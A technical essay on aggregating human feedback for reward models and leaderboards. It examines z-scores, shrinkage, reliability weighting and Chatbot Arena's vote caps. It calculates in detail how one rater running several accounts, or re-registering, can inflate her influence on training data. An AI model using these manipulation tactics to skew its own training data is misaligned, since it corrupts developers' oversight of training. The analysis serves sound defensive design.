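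The bound still holds when the win rates count accounts instead of people, but it then applies only to accounts. The proof lets wₖ be a fraction of whatever the win rates count. Suppose each account has equal weight, and one of ten raters opens five accounts while the others have one each. That rater's wₖ rises from 10% to 35.7%, and the limit rises from 55% to 67.9%. With enough accounts, the limit approaches 100%. If each comparison has equal weight instead, wₖ is a share of the comparisons. Splitting one rater's work across several accounts then gains nothing, but a group that labels ten times as much as others counts as ten times as large.

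The difference between lying and splitting is clearest with only two answers. Their win rates add up to one, so the rule gives each answer with probability equal to its share of supporters. If the tenth rater always prefers A and the other nine always prefer B, the model answers A 10% of the time, and no false report can increase this. If she opens five accounts and reports honestly from each, the model answers A 35.7% of the time.

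## Standardizing each rater's scores: a translation experiment

Giving each rater equal weight corrects for differences in how much people label, but not in how they use a rating scale. In many pipelines, raters score one response at a time, for example from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between two. A lenient rater may give fours and fives to responses that a strict rater would give twos and threes, and a cautious rater may use only the middle of the scale. If developers average the raw scores, a response can rank higher merely because it went to lenient raters.

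The usual remedy is to replace each score with a z-score:

z = (score − mean of the account's scores) / (standard deviation of the account's scores)

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. Suppose a strict rater gives three responses 1, 2 and 3, a lenient one gives them 3, 4 and 5, and a third uses the whole scale and gives them 1, 3 and 5. Standardizing turns all three sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. It keeps the order of an account's scores and the relative distances between them, but removes their level and spread. If an account gives everything the same score, its standard deviation is zero and its z-scores are undefined. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) sets them all to zero in that case.

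Standardizing each rater's scores makes them easier to compare across people, but it also makes the value of each score depend on the other scores in the same account. Someone with several accounts can choose what those other scores are.

### Sixteen students and 800 translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested standardization in an early experiment on training a translation model from human judgments. They used 400 pairs of English machine translations of German sentences from TED talks. The translations in each pair were similar in length but differed in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one by one on a five-point scale, and 14 students chose the better translation in each pair. The experiment repeated a quarter of the material to check whether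 raters agreed with themselves.

Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one for perfect agreement and zero for the level expected by chance. Agreement between raters was 0.2308 for the raw ratings and 0.2385 for the pairs. Standardizing the ratings raised it to 0.2820, the only statistically significant difference among the three figures. Agreement was still low, so most of the disagreement had causes other than leniency or a narrow use of the scale. Dropping the eight least consistent raters raised agreement on the standardized ratings much more, to 0.5059.

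They then averaged the standardized ratings of each translation, rescaled the averages to run from zero to one, and trained a reward model to predict them. To keep it from overfitting to so few ratings, they added 90,000 translations from other sources with automatically computed scores. They trained a second reward model on the pairs, using the Bradley-Terry model. The model trained on ratings ranked new translations better. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.22 with an automatic measure of quality, compared with 0.13 for the model trained on pairs.

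Finally, they used each reward model to train the translation system. They measured the result in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human reference. The system's score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings, and to 27.8 with the one trained on pairs. Training directly on reference translations would have gained up to seven points, but the ratings were much cheaper to collect.

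The 1.1-point gain shows that a small set of ratings can improve a translation system. Kreutzer and colleagues report no system trained on the raw ratings, so their results don't show how much standardizing contributed.

### Where the method survives

Later tests weakly support standardizing. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, drew many simulated evaluations from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They checked how often one evaluation confirmed every significant difference between translation systems found in another. Standardizing made the rankings more stable, but the improvement was often modest when raters had equal workloads and the same person rated all translations of a document. It was larger when workloads were very uneven or different people rated a document's translations. Because a better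 study design avoids both problems, Riley and colleagues recommend standardizing with z-scores only weakly.

Google still uses per-rater z-scores for MetricX, a model that scores translations. Part of its training data consists of ratings from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts, for nearly 50 language pairs. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that these raters follow different strategies, so standardizing often makes their ratings more useful. Standardizing doesn't help with ratings from the small group of professionals who mark errors according to a rubric. The newer version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), also starts its training on z-scores, from annual translation evaluations between 2015 and 2023.

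These ratings influence a current translation model. According to the Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the 2024 version of MetricX is one of five reward models used in TranslateGemma's reinforcement learning, and it also selects some of the translations for earlier training. Each rater's influence is reduced because MetricX has a second training stage that uses raw ratings and relies mostly on the professionals.

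*QoNext* (2025) describes a chatbot study that also used this method. Over 70 people gave 15,768 ratings to chatbot answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers standardized each rater's scores, then averaged the standardized scores for each experimental condition.

### The most one account can do for one item

None of these researchers consider a rater with several accounts, so we worked out the remaining figures in this calculation ourselves, using the definition of a z-score.

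Suppose a rater wants to raise one item, the target, with an account that rates m items. She gives the target a high score and the other m − 1 items the same low score. If the gap between the two scores is g, the account's mean is g/m above the low score, so the target is g(m − 1)/m above the mean. The standard deviation is g√(m − 1)/m. Dividing one by the other gives

z-score of the target = √(m − 1)

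The target's standardized score is 9.95 if the account has 100 ratings, 3 if it has ten, and 1 if it has two. The gap g cancels out, so giving the target a 4 and everything else a 3 produces the same score as giving it a 5 and everything else a 1.

No other set of scores gives the target a higher z-score. An account's z-scores always add up to zero, and their squares add up to m. If the target's z-score is z, the others must add up to −z, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Giving the others equal scores therefore leaves as much of the total m as possible for the target.

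To do this, the rater has to give up expressing her opinion of every other item. With 100 ratings, the other 99 items each get a z-score of about −0.10.

### Ten accounts instead of one

She now joins a pool of 20 honest raters whose z-scores for the target average zero. She has time for 100 ratings. Her influence is how far she moves the target's average z-score, which the reward model learns to predict.

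With one account, she moves the average by 9.95/21, or 0.47. If she opens ten accounts, rates the target from each and fills up each account with nine other items, the target gets ten z-scores of 3. The average then moves by 30/30, or 1.00. With fifty accounts of two ratings each, it moves by 50/70, or 0.71. In general, k accounts of equal size give

shift = k√(100/k − 1) / (20 + k) = √(k(100 − k)) / (20 + k)

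The shift peaks at 1.02, with about 14 accounts. Beyond that, each added account gives the target another vote but leaves fewer ratings in each one, which lowers the z-scores enough to outweigh the extra vote. With 100 accounts of one rating each, all her z-scores are zero and she has no influence.

With n honest raters in the pool and T ratings to divide among accounts, the best number of accounts is nT/(T + 2n). As n grows, this approaches T/2, or two ratings per account, and the split gain approaches about √T/2, which is five for 100 ratings.

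For comparison, suppose the developers average raw scores from 1 to 5, and honest scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. One raw point then equals one standard deviation, so the raw and standardized shifts can be compared directly. One account that gives the target a 5 raises the target's average by 2/21, or 0.095. Ten such accounts raise it by 20/30, or 0.67.

Standardizing therefore increases the shift a rater can cause with one account but reduces the split gain. A single account has about five times as much influence, because the rater can raise the target's z-score by making her other ratings more alike. Using ten accounts multiplies her influence by only about two, compared with seven under raw scores. With more than 20 accounts, raw scores allow the larger shift, because each account can still rate the target a full two points above the mean.

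The figures depend slightly on the formula for the standard deviation. Allouah and colleagues divide by m − 1 instead of m, which lowers the z-scores most in small accounts. With their formula, ten accounts move the average by 0.95, and the split gain is 2.01 instead of 2.11.

The gain in this attack comes from rating the same target repeatedly. If each of the ten accounts instead raises a different item, each item gets a z-score of 3, the same as it would get from a single account with ten high scores and 90 low ones. If the platform assigns items at random from a large pool, two of her accounts will seldom see the same item, so she gains little from this attack.

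### Clipping the z-scores

A z-score of 9.95 looks like an error, and developers may want to limit such outliers. They could clip the scores, replacing every z-score above 3 with 3 and every one below −3 with −3.

With clipping, one account shifts the average by 3/21, or 0.14, instead of 0.47. But in an account with ten ratings, the target's z-score is already 3, so clipping doesn't change it and ten such accounts still shift the average by 1.00. The split gain therefore rises from about two to seven.

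The sevenfold gain is the same as for raw scores because both rules set a fixed maximum for each account. If every account can reach that maximum, k accounts have 21k/(20 + k) times the influence of one, whatever the maximum is.

The table gives the shift in the target's average, with the split gain in brackets.

| Accounts | Ratings in each | Raw scores | z-scores | z-scores clipped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
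| 1 | 100 | 0.10 (1) | 0.47 (1) | 0.14 (1) |
| 5 | 20 | 0.40 (4.2) | 0.87 (1.8) | 0.60 (4.2) |
| 10 | 10 | 0.67 (7.0) | 1.00 (2.1) | 1.00 (7.0) |
| 20 | 5 | 1.00 (10.5) | 1.00 (2.1) | 1.00 (7.0) |
| 50 | 2 | 1.43 (15.0) | 0.71 (1.5) | 0.71 (5.0) |
| 100 | 1 | 1.67 (17.5) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The effect of clipping also depends on when developers do it. For MetricX, Juraska and colleagues average the z-scores for each passage and then clip the average to between −1 and 1. With 20 honest raters, this would leave the shift from one account at 0.47 and cap the shift from any number of accounts at 1.00, so the split gain could not exceed 2.1. With only two honest raters, one account would move the average by 9.95/3, or 3.3, before clipping. Extra accounts would add nothing, but only because one account would already push the passage to the top of the scale.

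Converting ratings to percentiles is another way to limit outliers. *ReasonEdit* (2026) describes a reward model for critiques of edited images, trained on ratings from 1 to 5. Its developers considered z-scores unsuitable because such ratings take only a few values and do not follow a bell curve. They converted each rating into a percentile within the annotator's own ratings, averaged the percentiles across annotators, and then mapped the average onto the scale of a normal distribution.

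Suppose the same 20 honest raters put the target at the 50th percentile on average, and tied items share the middle of their range. An account with 100 ratings can put the target at 99.5%, and one with ten ratings can put it at 95%. Adding one 100-rating account raises the average percentile to 52.4%, which is 0.06 on the final scale. Adding ten 10-rating accounts instead raises it to 65%, or 0.39, for a split gain of about 6.5. Percentiles resemble clipping here because giving one account ten times as many ratings barely raises its maximum effect.

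The developers also checked each annotator's distribution of scores and excluded one annotator with a severe bias. This check would probably catch an account with one 5 and ninety-nine 1s, but an account with one 5 and nine 1s is less conspicuous, since the rater may have received a poor batch.

### When raters score different items

So far the honest raters' z-scores have been a fair measure of their opinions. This holds only if their batches are of similar quality, because an account's mean score depends on the items it received as well as its holder's leniency.

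Suppose two raters use the same ten-point scale and agree on the value of every item. The first scores three items, worth 1, 2 and 3. The second scores the same items worth 1 and 2, plus two others worth 4 and 10. The item worth 3 is the best in its batch and gets a z-score of 1.22, while the item worth 4 is slightly below the mean of its batch and gets −0.07. Standardizing therefore ranks the item worth 3 well above the item worth 4, although both raters would rank them the other way. Adding more raters with the same two batches does not correct the order.

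Allouah and colleagues prove that other ways of normalizing scores share this problem with z-scores. Suppose that all raters have the same underlying preferences, although each may use a different scale and score only some of the items. Suppose also that every item has many raters, and that for any two raters there is at least one pair of items that both have scored, with each rater giving the two items different scores. A rule satisfies "sparse unanimity" if it then recovers the shared scores, up to a change of scale. No rule can do this if it normalizes each rater's scores in isolation and then combines the results item by item. The theorem covers z-scores, rescaling to a range from zero to one, and any other normalization that meets a few mild conditions, whether the developers then take the mean or the median.

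The proof uses a long list of items whose true values are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each rater scores the items worth 1 and 2, plus one other. If the third item is worth 10, its z-score is 1.407, and if it is worth 100, its z-score is 1.414. The true values differ by 90, but the z-scores are almost equal because each item is much better than the other two in its batch. As the numbers of items and raters grow, the correlation between the results and the true values falls towards zero.

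Standardizing can still be useful, since the theorem concerns exact recovery in the worst case. Riley and colleagues found that z-scores helped most when different people rated different translations of a document. They also found that it was better to give all translations of a document to the same rater. In one of their two datasets, this roughly doubled the stability of the rankings compared with unrestricted assignment.

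A person with several accounts can create unequal batches on purpose. Suppose a rater honestly gives two items a 1, two items a 5, and both her favourite and its rival a 3. If she rates all six from one account, the favourite and the rival both have a z-score of zero. If she can choose which account rates which item, she puts the favourite in an account with the two 1s and the rival in another with the two 5s. The favourite's z-score rises to 1.41 and the rival's falls to −1.41.

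She has rated every item honestly and none twice, yet she has created a gap of 2.83 between two items she considers equal. With one account, she could create a gap of at most 2 by lying about only these two items. This is pure splitting, and the split gain has no finite value because her influence on the gap was zero with one account and honest ratings.

Random assignment would remove most of her control over the batches. Small accounts would still get unequal batches by chance, which is one reason to correct a rater's apparent bias only partially until she has rated more items. Allouah and colleagues conclude that a full solution has to scale raters against one another, but warn that a dishonest rater could then distort other raters' scales as well as her own scores.

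### Why comparisons have no mean to remove

Comparisons avoid the problem of lenient raters from the start. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so any bonus a lenient rater adds to every score cancels out. She has the same chance of choosing A over B as a strict rater with the same taste.

Applying the z-score formula anyway changes nothing. If each comparison is recorded as a 1 for the chosen response and a 0 for the other, every account has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of ½, whatever its holder prefers and however many comparisons it contains. Standardizing therefore turns every 1 into +1 and every 0 into −1. Splitting an account doesn't affect these values, so the rule remains split-neutral under a plain sum of losses.

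Comparisons can still reflect personal habits, such as a tendency to choose the answer on the left. Those habits are harder to correct than leniency, and Kreutzer and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that pairwise judgments have no normalization strategy like the one for ratings. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, add that a preference between two outputs doesn't show whether both are good or both are bad. A rating does show this, as long as developers can tell a poor batch of outputs from a strict rater.

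## Estimating each rater's bias and reliability from past labels

If a new account's first three scores are all high, its holder may be lenient or may have received three good responses. Full standardization subtracts the account's mean in either case. Developers can instead remove a small part of the apparent bias at first, and more as the account supplies more ratings. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each account's estimated bias towards the average bias of all accounts.

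### How far to trust a few ratings

Suppose that the developers know the true value of every item, and that each rating is the true value plus the rater's constant bias plus random noise. Across raters, the bias has a mean of zero and a variance of t. The noise has a variance of s. If an account's m ratings are on average d points above the true values, d is an estimate of its bias, with an error variance of s/m. When bias and noise both follow a normal distribution, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

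estimated bias = ω × d, where ω = t / (t + s/m)

If s = 1 and t = 0.25, an account whose five ratings average 0.9 points too high gets an estimated bias of 0.5. With 100 ratings and the same average, the estimate would be 0.87. For an account with five ratings, shrinkage lowers the expected squared error to 0.11, compared with 0.20 if the developers subtract the whole of d and 0.25 if they correct nothing.

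### PEBS

In practice developers know neither the true values nor the two variances, and have to estimate them. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100 under stable identifiers. (PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage.)

The method starts from one reward model, which Raj trained on the pooled comparisons of many PRISM participants. For each of 1,394 raters with at least six ratings, it then fits a straight line from the reward model's scores to the rater's own:

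rating = α × reward + β + noise

The slope α is the number of rating points the rater gives per point of reward, and the offset β is her baseline. Lines fitted to a few ratings vary a lot by chance, so PEBS estimates t for slopes by taking the variance of the fitted slopes across raters and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. If the result is negative, PEBS sets the estimate to zero. It then moves each slope towards the population average using the formula above, and does the same for the offsets.

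Raj measured how well the lines predicted held-back ratings. A single line for all raters had a root mean squared error of 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced the error to 23.73, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, 8.58% below the single line. Most of this gain came from fitting raters separately, even without shrinkage. Shrunken offsets alone achieved nearly all of it, reducing the error by 7.46%. On PluriHarms, a set of 15,000 harm ratings by 100 people, the error fell by 9.66%. The PRISM gain shrank to 5.88% when the held-back ratings came from conversations not used to fit the lines.

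The reward model picked the preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs both before and after PEBS, because a linear adjustment with a positive slope never changes the order of two scores.

### What survives when a rater splits

Now suppose that developers use shrinkage to correct the ratings that train the reward model. A rater adds a constant b to every rating. On average the correction removes ωb, so the part that stays in the data is

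1 − ω = s / (s + mt)

With s = 1 and t = 0.25, 3.8% of the bias remains in one account of 100 ratings, and 44% remains in accounts of five ratings. The developers have too little evidence against any one of the five-rating accounts, although they would have plenty if they could combine the ratings.

In the table, the split gain is the total bias left in the data divided by the bias one account would leave. The last column uses Raj's variance estimates for PRISM, where s/t is about 4.8 instead of 4.

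| Accounts | Ratings in each | Bias that survives | Split gain | Bias that survives, PRISM variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.8% | 1 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 20 | 16.7% | 4.3 | 19.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 28.6% | 7.4 | 32.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 44.4% | 11.6 | 48.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 80.0% | 20.8 | 82.7% |

Shrinkage limits how much bias each account can leave in the data. An account with m ratings leaves as much as ms/(s + mt) uncorrected ratings would. This number rises with m but stays below s/t, so if s/t = 4, no account can leave as much bias as four uncorrected ratings. Twenty accounts with five ratings each can together leave as much as about 44. Subtracting all of d would remove a constant bias from accounts of any size, but it would add more noise to the small ones.

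A constant bias is useful only to a rater who can choose which items she rates. If she rates only her favourites, her bias raises their scores, but if the platform assigns items at random, her bias raises the scores of good and bad items alike. If she instead raises half of her items by two points and lowers the other half by two, her average bias is zero, so the correction removes nothing and she doesn't need extra accounts.

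The formula also applies to part of Community Notes, the fact-checking scheme of the social network X, in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate the notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how X models a rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's baseline, the note's helpfulness and a term for how well their viewpoints match. X fits the model by minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty of λ times the square of each rater's baseline. If the other terms are held fixed, the penalty leaves λ/(λ + m) of a rater's leniency uncorrected, which is the formula above with λ in place of s/t. Each new account gets its own penalty term, and so a new allowance of uncorrected leniency.

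### Where PEBS differs from the simple model

PEBS as published doesn't give any rater more influence on the reward model, because it leaves that model unchanged and only converts its scores to each rater's scale. The gains from splitting apply if developers use the corrected scores in training. In a similar experiment, Raj relabelled comparisons with the corrected rewards and trained new language models on them. Accuracy on the comparisons of unseen users rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another.

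PEBS also has no true values to measure bias against, so it uses the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons from many of the same raters. A rater who supplied a large share of those comparisons can shift the scores towards her own taste and look less biased.

Very small accounts receive no individual correction. At around three ratings per person, shrinkage predicted worse than using the same line for everybody, and Raj recommends using that single line until a rater has five ratings. A rater with 25 accounts of four ratings each would then keep all of her bias, whereas the simple model would leave half of it.

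Splitting one rater's work across several accounts is a less effective way to move the population average, at least for slopes. PEBS weights each account's slope by its precision, which grows in proportion to the number of ratings, so twenty small accounts together affect the average about as much as one large one. But the variance across raters counts every account once, however many ratings it has.

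### Weights from self-consistency

Some raters answer erratically, with no steady bias to correct. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) proposes multiplying the loss on each judgment by a weight that can depend on how consistently the rater answers repeated items. The weight can be zero or one, or rise gradually with consistency.

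One analysis of PluriHarms tested what happens when inconsistent raters are removed. It measured consistency by how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. It then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority's view on whether the prompt was harmful. According to the headline figure, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority for 18.6% of prompts. But in the appendix, the majority changes for only 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) when just the more consistent half of the raters vote, and for 11 when just the less consistent half do. The two counts add up to 18.7% of prompts, so the headline figure may have combined them.

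Even 11% is a large effect for a step that seems routine. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so weighting raters by consistency would also give stricter raters more influence. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such weights would improve a reward model, and they warn that a person can be perfectly consistent about the wrong thing.

The running example illustrates the warning. The tenth rater always picks the short answer, so she would never contradict herself on a repeated pair. The other nine choose at random, so they would contradict themselves half the time. If each account's weight per comparison equals its rate of agreement with itself, her share of the total weight rises from 10% to 18.2%, though she has only one account. If the weight is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement, her share is 100%.

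Extra accounts make a rater's consistency more expensive to test, though they don't make her look more consistent, since each account is tested separately. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, and say a reliable estimate takes 15 to 20 repeats. At those rates, an account needs roughly 190 to 400 items before its score is reliable. An account with 20 comparisons would contain only one or two repeats. To test five such accounts reliably, the platform would have to buy 75 to 100 repeated judgments from a person supplying only 100 comparisons in all. It would more likely give small accounts a default weight.

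Alimohammadi and colleagues estimate each rater's reliability without test items. They fit X's model once, measure the variance of each rater's ratings around the model's predictions for that rater, and refit the model with each rater weighted by the inverse of that variance. A rater who disagrees with the majority in a predictable way therefore keeps her weight. In a test on Community Notes data, this method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

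This method may favour small accounts. The model fits two numbers to each rater, a baseline and a viewpoint, and with few ratings those two numbers absorb much of the scatter. Without penalties on the fit, the measured variance would average 98% of the true variance for an account with 100 ratings, but 60% for an account with five. A rater who split 100 ratings into accounts of five would look more consistent than she is, and each of her ratings would count about 1.6 times as much. X's penalties weaken this effect, and calculating the variance by dividing by m − 2 instead of m, the number of ratings in the account, would remove most of it.

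### Weights from agreement with others

Judging raters by whether they agree with one another takes even less work, because any item with several votes can serve as a test. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simple version for product labels. Every rater starts with the same weight. After each vote, those who agreed with the weighted majority gain a fixed amount of weight, up to a maximum, and those who disagreed lose the same amount, down to zero.

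Suppose each rater starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1, up to a maximum of 2, when she agrees with the majority and falls by 0.1 when she doesn't. If a rater with one account disagrees with two honest raters on ten items, her weight falls to zero and theirs rise to 2. If she votes on the same items from three accounts, she has the majority from the first item. After ten items each of her accounts has a weight of 2, and the rule treats the honest raters as unreliable, with a weight of zero. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of crowd work, also describes how accounts under one person share their answers, and how the platform may reject independent workers who differ from them.

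This strategy requires the rater to vote three times on each item, so it is a form of duplicating, and it fails if her accounts are seldom assigned the same item. It doesn't work when raters are scored on self-consistency, because no account's answers affect another account's score.

The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) has a similar weakness. It estimates each annotator's reliability by maximum likelihood, then gives a comparison more weight in direct preference optimization the more strongly its reliable annotators agree. A comparison counts for less if one of three annotators dissents, but it counts in full if all three accounts belong to one person, because they agree perfectly.

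Rules that weight raters by agreement also reduce the influence of honest people with unusual views, who may respond by conforming. In September 2022, X began scoring Community Notes raters on whether their ratings matched a note's eventual status. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that people who had been active before the change moved more than those who joined after it. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, so the scoring may not be the only cause. A rater who expects to lose influence by disagreeing can vote with the majority or keep disagreeing from a new account.

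### Starting again under a new name

Any rule that lowers an account's weight based on its past labels must also set a default weight for new accounts. A rater whose weight has fallen below this default gains by abandoning her account and opening another. *WorkerRep* (2020), a design for a crowdsourcing platform, calls this a re-entry attack.

Under the retail rule, if the majority always outvotes a rater, her first vote has a weight of 1, her second 0.9 and her tenth 0.1. If she casts 100 votes, the first ten add up to 5.5 and the other 90 have no weight. If she divides the 100 votes equally among five accounts, each account starts at 1 and the total is 27.5. If she uses a new account for every vote, the total is 100. In a large pool, the split gain is therefore 5 with five accounts and about 18 with 100 accounts, and she never has to judge an item twice to get it.

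The same opportunity affects rules meant to keep raters honest. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes equal weights as current practice in RLHF and proposes basing them on each rater's past accuracy instead. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) designs such weights so that raters who care about their long-term influence have a reason to answer truthfully. This incentive works only if a rater can't escape her record by opening a new account.

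Shrinkage makes it hard to avoid rewarding new accounts. The best guess about an unknown honest rater is that she is average, so a purely statistical rule treats every newcomer as average. This gives a rater with a below-average record a reason to open a new account.

### Making newcomers begin with less

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how much cooperation can survive when people can change names for free. In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each player cooperates or cheats. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history of a name, but not who is behind it. In each period, a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them.

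With permanent names, players can sustain nearly full cooperation by cheating only those who cheated in the previous period. With free names this fails, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's answer is that newcomers must pay dues. A newcomer cooperates, and an established player is allowed to cheat her, just often enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again. The average payoff is then close to

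1 − α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave in each period, this is about 0.95, compared with 1 under permanent names. Imposing dues on newcomers only after somebody has cheated would be kinder, but it would rarely spare them, because in a large population someone cheats by mistake in almost every period. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large enough relative to the rate of mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than dues.

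Their players use one name at a time, while a rater can run several accounts at once. A newcomer penalty for labelling therefore also has to limit the total weight of many small accounts. Suppose an account's first 20 comparisons count for nothing and each later one counts in full. The tenth rater, with 100 comparisons, has a weight of 80 with one account, 60 with two accounts of 50, and zero with five accounts of 20. Splitting never increases a rater's total weight under this rule, but two raters can increase their combined weight by sharing an account, because they lose 20 comparisons between them instead of 40.

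Deterring a rater from opening a new account can take a much longer probation. Suppose her weight has fallen to w per comparison, she plans R more comparisons, and a new account's comparisons count fully, but only after the first p. Her remaining work has a total weight of wR if she stays and R − p if she starts again, so she stays only if p is at least (1 − w)R. With 100 comparisons to go and a weight of one half, the probation must last 50 comparisons. If her weight is zero, it must cover all her remaining work. Honest newcomers would have to serve the same probation, and on a public site like *3D Arena* even a probation of 20 would keep most people's comparisons from counting.

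Community Notes has a milder version of this, in which new contributors must earn a minimum score by rating notes before they may write them. Because the score comes from agreement, they can earn it on uncontroversial notes. A labeller could likewise build up an account's weight on questions she doesn't care about and use it on those she does.

A fee for each account could replace the probation, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. They prefer that a trusted intermediary issue each person one pseudonym per community, using encryption that prevents the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. *AVeCQ* (2023), a crowdsourcing system that scores workers on quality, relies on a trusted registration authority for a similar purpose. Newcomers could then start with full weight, because nobody could be a newcomer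 twice. Such an authority can check that every registered person exists, but it can't check who does the work afterwards, and the Outlier trade exploits this gap.

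## Limiting votes per account: Chatbot Arena

Developers can also limit an account's influence without checking who is behind it or judging its past labels. They count its comparisons only up to a fixed number C, so the weight function is

f(m) = min(m, C)

The cap is meant to keep a few prolific accounts from dominating the data. An account's first C comparisons each have a weight of one, and later ones have no weight. If C is larger than every account's number of comparisons, the result is the plain sum over all comparisons. If C is no larger than the smallest number of comparisons from any account, every account has the same total weight.

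### From a limit to a price

If one rater supplies 1,000 comparisons and nine others supply 100 each, her share of the total is 52.6%. A cap of 100 comparisons per account cuts it to 10%, but she can restore it to 52.6% by spreading her work evenly over ten accounts. In general, under a cap of C, a rater with T comparisons needs T/C accounts, rounded up, to make them all count, and any accounts beyond that gain her nothing.

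In the running example, a cap of 50 gives each of the ten raters a weight of 50 and a share of 10%. If the tenth rater opens a second account and puts half of her comparisons in each, her combined weight is 100 out of 550, or 18.2%. The lead of short answers rises from 0.20 to 0.37 points. Five accounts with 20 comparisons each would give her the same share.

She now has more influence than she would have without a cap, because the other nine have lost half their comparisons. The table shows the same effect for the rater with 1,000 comparisons.

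| Cap | Share with one account | Accounts needed to count everything | Share with that many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 1 | 52.6% |
| 500 | 35.7% | 2 | 52.6% |
| 200 | 18.2% | 5 | 52.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 10% | 20 | 69.0% |
| 20 | 10% | 50 | 84.7% |

Lowering the cap to 100 votes per account reduces what a dishonest rater can do with one account. Lowering it further takes weight only from honest raters, so although she needs extra accounts, she also gains more from them.

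### How Arena collects and ranks votes

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, which was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, and users may vote as many times as they like.

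Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. An example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, uses only the two models and the winner from each vote. Since July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, battles that appear often have counted for less, so that models with few votes get fair treatment. This weight depends on the models in the battle, not on the voter, so the ranking step is split-neutral. Extra accounts can matter only earlier, when Arena limits what a user can do or decides which votes to discard.

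### Votes as training data

Developers can train models on the votes behind a leaderboard. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, promised in its policy to release 20% of the vote data periodically, with prompts and answers. It held back the rest to reduce the risk that developers would overfit their models to the benchmark. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, promised to share every vote behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but only some of the prompts and responses. The April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, again refers to sharing portions of the data.

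Under the same policy, data from the site can enter training more directly. When companies test unreleased models there, Arena shares conversation data to help them improve those models. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* describes an experiment in which more training data from the site improved a model's performance in the rankings, though it did slightly worse on other benchmarks. LMArena disputed the study's claims. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) credit open collections like Arena's public data with helping researchers train and evaluate reward models.

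Arena removes information that would link the data it shares to a user. Developers who receive the data may therefore be unable to cap votes per person, and would have to rely on the limits Arena set when it collected them.

### Arena's rules in 2026

According to a help page that Arena updated in April 2026, users need an account for direct chat with a model of their choice, side-by-side comparisons of named models, and the image and video arenas. The page doesn't list text battles among the features that require an account. Users can sign up with a Google account or an email address, but temporary addresses don't work. Logging in also raises a user's rate limits.

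Arena doesn't publish those limits. In March 2026 it said that it restricts the use of each model and the overall frequency of chats, and that nobody can pay to remove the restrictions. By June it had introduced a daily usage limit for all users. In August it was testing a daily balance of credits. In the text and code arenas, it exempted battle mode, in which users compare unnamed models. The credit balance therefore doesn't restrict votes in those battles, although the limits on chat frequency may still slow down someone who votes often.

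In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, and in January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently, with minimal effect on the rankings. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from battles that it inserts into some direct chats. These votes come from registered accounts because direct chat requires a login, and users have less control over how many they cast because Arena decides when the battles appear.

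### Caps per day, per item and over a lifetime

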